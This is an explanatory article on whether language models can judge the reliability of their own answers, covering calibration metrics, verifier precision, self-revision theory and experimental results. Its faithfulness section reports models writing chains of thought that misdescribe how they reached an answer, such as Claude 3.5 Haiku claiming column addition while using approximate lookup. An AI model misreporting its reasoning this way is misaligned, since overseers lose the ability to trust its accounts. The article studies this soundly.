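# Can language models accurately assess the reliability of their own reasoning?

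## What it means for a model to judge its own reasoning

Self-assessment, in a language model, is any judgement the model produces about whether its own answer or reasoning is right. It can be a percentage, a verdict on a finished solution, a decision to redo a step, or the rate at which the model repeats an answer when asked again. People want these signals because accuracy alone does not tell them which answers to trust. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. The one whose confidence drops on its errors is far more useful than the one that is equally confident when right and when wrong. The researchers also reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported how well confidence matches correctness.

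### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text the network reads at the next step. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which "The dog chased" has three possible continuations, "cat" with probability 0.66, "ball" with 0.24 and "car" with 0.10. About one time in three, the software draws a token other than "cat". A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to nearly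 0.9, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.5.

This is why two samples can differ. They can end up far apart because one different token early on changes the input to everything after it. Variation often remains even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The cause was server load, which changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This creates tiny numerical differences that can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

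Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, which is the confidence signal that takes the least computation. But this probability depends on the wording as well as the content, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes input for later ones, which breaks a hard problem into a series of easier ones. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a pretrained model on problems in maths, coding and logic, with rewards for correct final answers and a required format but no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME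 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew longer, and the model began to recheck its steps and suddenly used the word "wait" more often. The reward did not depend on whether the model reported its confidence accurately, and training reinforced rechecking only to the extent that it led to more correct answers.

### Five forms of self-assessment, on one sum

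A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 58 pencils. How many are left? The answer is 408 − 58 = 350. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 398, then subtracts 58 correctly and answers 340.

A model can also assess itself before it starts to answer, by forecasting whether it will be correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". The training target for each question was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. If the model correctly answers 350 in 21 of 30 runs of the pencil problem, the ideal forecast is 0.7. The forecast can't take the 398 into account because the model hasn't written it yet.

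The model may also recheck its work while it reasons. After writing 398, it writes "wait", works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, gets 408 and continues to 350. This kind of self-assessment usually produces no score, and a user who sees only the final answer won't know there was an error.

A verdict comes once the solution is complete. One can ask for a percentage, or do what Kadavath and colleagues did: show the model the question and its proposed answer, offer the options "True" and "False", and read off the probability of "True". They named this P(True). It rests on different evidence from a forecast, a point that *CALIBER* (2026) builds on: confidence that follows the reasoning can draw on the reasoning. A verdict on 340 can therefore take account of the faulty multiplication. It can also lean on the fact that the solution reads smoothly. And Kadavath and colleagues note an oddity that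 matters for everything below. A language model typically has no explicit way to tell tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. To judge its own work, it reads a text. (Where the verdict decides which answers to keep, researchers can also measure the resulting rise in accuracy, the verifier gain.)

Revision, or self-correction, also requires the model to reconsider its work and produce a new answer without outside feedback. The model may correct 340 to 350, keep 340, or replace it with another wrong number. Runs that already had 350 get the same instruction, and some of them may switch to a wrong answer. Revision combines two tasks, detecting an error and finding the right answer, and a score for the final answer doesn't measure them separately.

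Agreement across samples gives a measure of confidence without asking the model for one. If six of ten sampled solutions end in 350, three in 340 and one in 360, self-consistency takes the most frequent answer, 350, and uses the rate of agreement, 60%, as its confidence. In DeepSeek-AI's experiment, this kind of vote raised accuracy on the competition problems from 77.9% to 86.7%. It requires several full solutions, whereas a verdict needs only one short extra pass. It can also give high confidence to a repeated error. If a slip to 398 leads eight of ten runs to answer 340, the vote returns 340 with 80% confidence.

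### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer, whether right or wrong, cannot show that 80% was the correct confidence for it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the match into one figure. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that is correct, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

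ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, without grouping them into bins. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A model that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

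Take three invented models that each answer ten questions and get eight right.

| | Confidence in the 8 right answers | Confidence in the 2 wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 99% | 98% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sharp | 95% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its two mistakes because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The inflated model ranks its answers perfectly, but anyone who takes "98%" at face value will be badly misled. The sharp model is plainly the best choice, yet its ECE is worse than the flat model's. ECE also depends on the bins. The inflated model's ECE is 0.19 if 98% and 99% share a bin, and 0.20 with finer bins.

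The Brier score ranks the three correctly in this example because it responds to both qualities. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution (how far accuracy varies between confidence levels) and the uncertainty inherent in the questions. The flat model has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score of 0.16 comes entirely from the uncertainty of a process that succeeds eight times in ten (0.8 × 0.2).

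Real models show the mismatch too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong separation of right from wrong answers but high ECE in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Kadavath and colleagues found that a forecaster trained only on trivia ranked well on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.93, but gave poor probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.19. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.99, but cut the Brier score to 0.04.

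Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given a record of past answers, one can rescale inflated confidence without changing its order, and Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed a chat-trained model's calibration on three tests by changing a single temperature setting. But if a model gives every answer the same confidence, rescaling cannot produce a ranking. AUROC is therefore the better guide to whether a self-assessment contains any information about individual answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a ranking does not show whether the confidence numbers match actual accuracy. They are right when a user sees only one answer and one percentage.

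### Three questions

Studies of self-assessment tend to answer one of three questions: whether a model's self-assessment tracks correctness at all, whether it adds anything to signals that take less compute, and whether the model has information about its own reliability that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Readers tend to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

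Tracking is the weakest claim. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 establishes it, and a model can achieve that just by giving lower confidence to questions that look hard.

Testing whether a model's self-judgment adds information requires comparing it with signals that are already available. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models judge their own multiple-choice answers, then compared those judgments with the probability the model had already assigned to the answer, which requires no extra pass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions, Qwen-7B's self-judgment had an AUROC of 0.886, far better than the 0.555 for answer probability. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the smaller Qwen-1.5B's self-judgment scored 0.548 with the default prompt, which is better than guessing but below the 0.611 for answer probability. These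 comparisons also depend on how answer probability is calculated. Phalod's main baseline averaged the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but summing them often worked better. A self-judgment with a lower AUROC than answer probability might still add information when the two are combined, but the extra pass is hard to justify if the self-judgment is used alone.

The third question concerns privileged access, a term from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person knows directly but others have to infer from behaviour or measurements. In the pencil example, a verdict that catches the error 17 × 24 = 398 may well add information beyond the answer probability, but it involves no privileged access, because anyone who can multiply would catch the error too.

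Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, they have not introspected. The researchers then had four models write a sentence and report whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

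Predicting a model's correctness may not require information specific to that model, because models find many of the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probes worked, but probes that read a different model's activations mostly worked about as well. Two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong did a model's own activations give better predictions, and then only modestly for facts and not at all for maths. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence on privileged access mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access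 is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

If the answer to the third question is "no", self-assessment can still be useful, but another model, perhaps a better one, could assess the reasoning instead. Even a "yes" would not guarantee much, since the private information could be weak or might never affect the confidence the model states.

### Reliability and faithfulness

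Related research examines whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains in frontier models even under ordinary prompts. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. If the model in the pencil example really carries its 398 forward and arrives at 340, the chain is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong.

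A model can also give a correct answer that its written reasoning doesn't explain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct 13, without mentioning the change. The answer is right, but the written steps would not have led to it. The paper also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, on sums like 36 + 59, relied partly on a kind of lookup table for approximate values, then described its method as ordinary column addition with carrying. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allows for a chain that is correct at every step and still unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured faithfulness and correctness together and found no consistent link between them across datasets and models, although less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty.

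When a checker judges an answer by reading the chain of reasoning, an error in the chain can affect its verdict on the answer. A checker that goes through the triangle solution line by line will find the mistaken 16 and may reject a correct answer. It would then have judged the written argument accurately but the answer wrongly, so a study of self-assessment has to specify which judgment it scores.

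## When a second look can add information: the theory

When a model rechecks the pencil problem, the network that reads 17 × 24 = 398 has the same weights as the network that wrote it, and it works from the same question. Nothing has come in from outside. A general argument that rechecking cannot help starts from this fact and relies on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. The theorem concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function t,

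I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

When a model judges whether its answer is correct, all it has to go on is the question, the written solution and its weights. It computes its verdict from these, perhaps with some random sampling, so the verdict can carry less information about correctness than they do, but not more. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise this objection to their own subject, models that improve by evaluating their own answers. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves a version for chains of checkers. If every verdict derives from the same evidence, no combination of verdicts is more reliable than the best decision based on that evidence.

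The theorem is correct, but it compares the verdict with X, not with the first answer. In the pencil problem, anyone who can do the arithmetic can tell from the question alone that 340 is wrong, so a perfect verdict would not violate the inequality. The first pass failed to use all the information in the question. But rereading can't produce an obscure date that the model never learned in training and that isn't in the question. The argument therefore rules out a useful second look only where the evidence is missing or the first answer already made full use of it.

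### What a bounded reader can miss

Mutual information describes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show why that matters with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. With infinite computation anyone could decrypt them, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. To a real reader it is noise. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run:

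I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty after seeing X. If V contains ordinary language-processing functions, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is near zero for the encrypted text and well above zero for the decrypted text. Decryption therefore increases the information the reader can use, even though it is pure computation.

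Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure, instead describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. That wording is more accurate because the original quantity never rises. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement but accepts that extra computation can improve access to information below the ceiling. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticises classical information theory for assuming that observers have unlimited computational capacity.

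A language model is a bounded reader in this sense because it does a limited amount of computation per token. If it first answers 17 × 24 directly, a second pass that writes out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 does computation that the first pass skipped.

Huang and colleagues are more specific about what a first pass misses. It can miss the most likely answer, because that answer need not begin with the most likely token. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.55 and its best continuation has 0.4, for a total of 0.22. Another opening token has 0.45 and its best continuation has 0.9, for a total of 0.405. A model that always takes the most likely next token will miss the second answer, even though it is more probable. Finding the most likely full answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every input, whereas scoring an answer that is already written takes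 one pass. In their experiments on seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat picking the most likely token at each step. They conclude that self-improvement is computational rather than statistical, meaning that the model already contains the knowledge but in a form that is hard to extract.

### The gap between generating and verifying

How much better a model checks answers than it produces them is an empirical question. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. They sample many answers, give more weight to those the verifier rates highly (or drop those it rates poorly), and measure the change in accuracy. A solver that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so they also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. They drew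 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model judge its own answers.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point or negative for every model. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This fits the data processing argument, because recognising a fact and recalling it draw on the same stored knowledge.

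Sudoku should show the opposite pattern, because solving generalised Sudoku is NP-hard while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats. Yet on small 4 × 4 puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from checking their answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the answers it kept after checking were right about 26% of the time. The 7B and smaller versions gained essentially nothing. A task that is easier to check than to solve in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis after the fact, that most models were trained on worked checks of mathematics but few checks of Sudoku.

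On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the checking methods. With a verifier that reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Repeatedly training models on their own filtered answers shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. All of these were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found minimal gains from self-verification in newer reasoning models, which often recheck their work while solving a problem.

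### What an acceptance is worth

Three numbers determine how much a verdict helps. Let p be the solver's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true acceptance rate), and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). Out of all answers, a fraction pT are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right, known as precision, is therefore

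precision = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right and 28 wrong, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 54/82, or 65.9%. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus solver accuracy, which is 5.9 points here. If the verifier accepts only 30% of wrong answers, precision rises to 54/66, or 81.8%.

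| False acceptance rate (T = 0.9) | Precision if the solver is right 60% of the time | Precision if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 65.9% | 92.0% |
| 0.3 | 81.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 98.8% |

When T equals F, the two rates cancel and precision is p, whether the verifier accepts 90% of all answers or 10%. Making the verifier stricter or more lenient doesn't help unless it accepts right and wrong answers at different rates. If F exceeds T, the gain is negative, and it would be better to keep the answers the verifier rejects.

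Aksu derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and expresses it in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F. In the example, the odds rise from 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to about 1.93 (1.5 × 0.9/0.7), which is again a probability of 65.9%. Precision depends on T and F only through their ratio, so a verifier with T = 0.45 and F = 0.35 has the same precision. But it accepts 41% of answers rather than 82%, so someone who resamples until an answer passes needs twice as many attempts on average.

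The gain from resampling is also limited. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a model makes N attempts and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, its chance of submitting a right answer is precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s is the share of answers the verifier accepts. With the numbers above and F = 0.7, one attempt gives 54%, which is worse than using no verifier, because the verifier rejects some right answers and nothing replaces them. Two attempts give 63.7%, and further attempts can't raise the chance above 65.9%, the verifier's precision.

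The ceiling holds when questions are equally difficult, but real questions vary. Suppose half are easy, with p = 1, and half are hard, with p = 0.2. Average accuracy is still 60%, and 65.9% of accepted answers are still right. But if the model must answer every question, resampling until the verifier accepts gives 100% on the easy half and only 24% on the hard half, an average of 62%. Most of the 5.9-point gain among accepted answers came from the verifier accepting more answers to easy questions than to hard ones. Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain predicted actual improvement across 144 pairs of solver and verifier, and that the correlation strengthened as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten. The metric seems sound for comparing pairs, but it can overestimate how many points resampling will add.

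### When another check counts

Suppose the same verifier rechecks an answer it has accepted and accepts it again. If its errors in the two checks are independent, right answers pass both checks 81% of the time and wrong ones 49% of the time, and precision rises from 65.9% to 71.3%. If it makes the same errors both times, every answer that passed the first check is certain to pass the second, so the second acceptance adds no information and precision stays at 65.9%.

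When errors are only partly shared, precision can fall outside the range between these two figures. Suppose the verifier repeats every false acceptance, but its rejections of right answers are random each time. This could happen if persuasive mistakes always get through while sound work is occasionally rejected by chance. Among answers that passed the first check, wrong ones then pass the second every time and right ones 90% of the time, so precision drops to 63.4%. The second check's effect on precision depends on the ratio between these two pass rates.

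Taking a majority vote of verdicts can lower precision even when the verdicts are independent. If each verdict has a 90% chance of accepting any right answer and a 70% chance of accepting any wrong one, the majority of three accepts 97.2% of right answers and 78.4% of wrong ones, and precision falls from 65.9% to 65.0%. With enough verdicts, the majority accepts everything and the gain disappears. Iyengar shows that more votes lower the ceiling exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, but not on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

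When a model checks its own answer, the check will probably share some of the answer's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on medical questions about images, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even with authorship hidden. But the errors don't overlap completely. Song and colleagues compared several ways of asking one model to check its work, such as reading off the probability of "Correct" or asking for reasoning and then a score out of ten, and found that the results correlated only weakly. For Qwen-2 1.5B, these two methods gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both. For the 7B version, combining them added only 0.3 points to the better method's gap.

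*VeriHarness* (2026) lists further ways in which a model with fixed weights can check better than it generated. Comparing several attempts reveals disagreements that can't be seen in any single attempt. A checker can also devote its whole context to one claim. If it looks up a source or reruns a calculation, the data processing argument no longer applies, because the result is new evidence. An error will still go undetected if every attempt makes it and no one examines the claim.

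### Revision and its two rates

A verdict leaves the answer alone. A revision changes it, and that takes a different calculation. Let k be the chance that the model keeps a right answer right, and c the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Starting from accuracy p,

new accuracy = p·k + (1 − p)·c

With p = 0.8, k = 0.95 and c = 0.10, revision lowers accuracy from 80% to 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%. The model changes only one right answer in twenty to a wrong one, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If c is 0.30 instead, revision raises accuracy to 82%.

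Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this equation is exact bookkeeping and not a hypothesis about models. Revision helps when

c > (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (1 − k)

and the multiplier p/(1 − p) climbs steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than about 5.3% of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. The same habits of revision can therefore help a weak solver and hurt a strong one, so a drop in accuracy after revision doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at spotting errors.

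The total numbers of right answers before and after revision aren't enough to calculate the two rates either. In a published test, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-revision. Reitich calculates that it could have changed 8 right answers to wrong ones and fixed none of its 9 errors, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and fixed all 9.

When the model retries only the answers it rejects, its verdicts determine which answers can change. Suppose the verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.7, and a fresh attempt is right 60% of the time, regardless of the earlier one. Then a right answer stays right with probability k = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, a wrong answer is corrected with probability c = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and one round raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. c is low mostly because the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, so the model never retries them.

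If k and c stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where a further round changes nothing. Setting a = a·k + (1 − a)·c gives

long-run accuracy = c ÷ (1 − k + c)

For k = 0.95 this is 66.7% with c = 0.10 and 85.7% with c = 0.30. It is also the break-even point: a model that starts above it loses accuracy by revising, and one that starts below it gains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrive at the same limit. They call k the confidence level and c the critique score, and express accuracy after t rounds as

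Acc_t = Upp − α^t (Upp − Acc_0)

where Upp = c/(1 − k + c), α = k − c, and Acc_0 is the starting accuracy. The distance to the limit shrinks by the factor α in each round. With k = 0.95 and c = 0.30, accuracy goes from 80% to 82%, then 83.3%, and creeps towards 85.7%. "Upp" stands for upper bound, a slightly misleading name, since accuracy can also fall towards it from above.

Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revision, using eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The curves matched closely. When they artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct at levels from 0% to 100%, it converged on the same final value each time. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell round by round towards a lower limit. That limit would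 have been 100% if the model had never changed a right answer to a wrong one (k = 1). They write that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback.

That verdict depends on the theory's assumptions that each round sees only the latest answer and that k and c don't change. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but they may not be constant elsewhere. For example, if ten of 20 wrong answers have a 60% chance of repair and the other ten have none, the average c is 0.30 in the first round. That round repairs about six answers, leaving 14 errors, ten of which have no chance of repair, so the average c falls to 0.17. The rates also depend on the questions and the prompt. Reitich found that estimates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic could mispredict results when the mix of difficulty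 changed. A better prompt or a tool can also change the limit.

### Checking every step

A long solution gives a model many places to go wrong, and a reasoning model can check at each of them. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyse this case in a paper for the NeurIPS conference. Their model proposes a step, judges it, and either moves on or throws the step away and tries again. They prove that this improves accuracy, or at least does no harm, if and only if

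e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

Here e₋ is the chance of rejecting a correct step and e₊ the chance of accepting an incorrect one. In the notation above, e₋ is 1 − T and e₊ is F, so the condition is T ≥ F. A weak verifier is enough if it is better than chance. This follows from applying the precision formula to steps instead of answers. Suppose each step is right 90% of the time and a problem takes ten steps. Without checking, the model gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of problems right. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.7, an accepted step is right 92% of the time, and this two-point gain per step raises the accuracy of the whole solution by nine points, to 44%. With F = 0.3, the solution is right 70% of the time.

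The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Every accepted step brings the problem one unit closer to an answer, and after a wrong step the model can't reach a right answer unless it backtracks. The error rates are the same at every step, each retry has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, and the budget for retries is infinite. The assumption that earlier failures don't affect a retry matters most for real models. A rejection is often a sign that the model finds the step hard, so its next attempt is also likely to fail, and Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections then becomes stricter. With a finite budget, false rejections can also stop the model from finishing. The expected number of steps is the length of the problem divided by the acceptance rate, so a verifier that keeps rejecting good steps may use up the budget before the model reaches an answer.

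The theorem also covers backtracking, where the model returns to an earlier step after m rejections in a row. On sufficiently long problems, backtracking beats simple retrying if the model rejects steps more often after a mistake than before one, and if m is large enough that the model doesn't give up on a sound position too early.

They tested the theory by training tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, without any natural language. The models had 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Checking and retrying raised accuracy for the 4- and 16-million-parameter models on hard problems within their training range. The smallest models did not reliably benefit, and the smallest multiplication model often rejected correct steps, which badly hurt its accuracy. Backtracking helped on Sudoku, where a broken rule is visible on the board,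 but not on multiplication, where finding an earlier mistake means redoing all the steps before it. For some models, learning to verify also improved the steps themselves, even when checking was turned off at test time. The best Sudoku model matched OpenAI's o3-mini.

However, these models learned to verify from practice steps that a rule-based checker had labelled right or wrong, so outside information had already entered through training. Reinforcement learning on final answers then raised accuracy on familiar kinds of problems, but it did not make the multiplication models better verifiers overall. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited budget during training, which made false rejections harmful, and to how easily training can shift a network's verdicts towards "correct" by adjusting a few parameters in its output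 layer.

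## Tests of stated confidence

Only measurement can show whether a model's judgments of its answers indicate which ones are correct, and the result depends on how researchers ask. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it sees its own answer. Measuring it requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold, but researchers can ask any chatbot for a percentage or a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a prompt in which a model sees its earlier answer and must choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without explaining the choice.

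A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that this number will match P(True), which is a quantity the network computes.

### From token probabilities to stated numbers

Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested models without chat training, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. Letters help because they reduce each answer to one token, so probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

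They used P(True) for open answers on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and short programs. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, although models tended to find their own answers plausible. Worked examples mainly improved the calibration of P(True) and did little to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. P(True) improved more when the model saw several of its other attempts before judging an answer. The trained forecaster, P(IK), gave higher forecasts when the prompt included a relevant document or a good hint for a maths problem.

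Companies then began training chatbots on human ratings of their replies, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the confidence such models state is better calibrated than those probabilities. The tests covered ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 for its answer probabilities and 0.024 for its stated percentages. ChatGPT's fell from 0.140 to 0.068.

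Asking a model for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped further. On the science questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. This much-cited result therefore shows that stated confidence did better than a rough measure of agreement between answers, but not that it did better than the probabilities themselves. The improvement was also mostly in calibration. On a measure of how well confidence identifies which answers to keep, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on trivia with the sampled probabilities and 0.937 with the stated ones. When GPT-4 stated its confidence in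 a single guess on TruthfulQA, its calibration error was still 0.350.

### Does the extra question pay for itself?

Phalod's comparison of self-judgment with answer probability covered five small open models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

The main baseline, LL-AVG, averages the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, picks the option with the highest average, and converts the averages into probabilities that sum to one. The chosen option's probability is the confidence. A second baseline, LL-SUM, uses sums instead of averages. Self-verification is P(True) for the option that LL-AVG picked.

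| AUROC | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: self-verification | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
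| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Compared with LL-AVG, self-verification looks excellent on ARC for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen-7B's gain is clearly more than noise, and it is 0.07, compared with 0.33 on ARC. TinyLlama and the distilled DeepSeek model score well below the baseline. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is worse than guessing, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Reversing its verdicts would give 0.637, better than either baseline, but knowing to reverse them would require a set of marked answers.

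Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. That fits TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a misconception will tend to rate it as true again when it checks its answer. But the two question sets differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this difference.

The DeepSeek result deserves less weight than it might seem to. The model was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought, but in this experiment it wrote nothing. It got 27.8% of the ARC questions right and TinyLlama got 27.9%, while guessing among four options gives about 25%. A model that is practically guessing gets answers right by luck, which leaves little for any self-assessment to detect.

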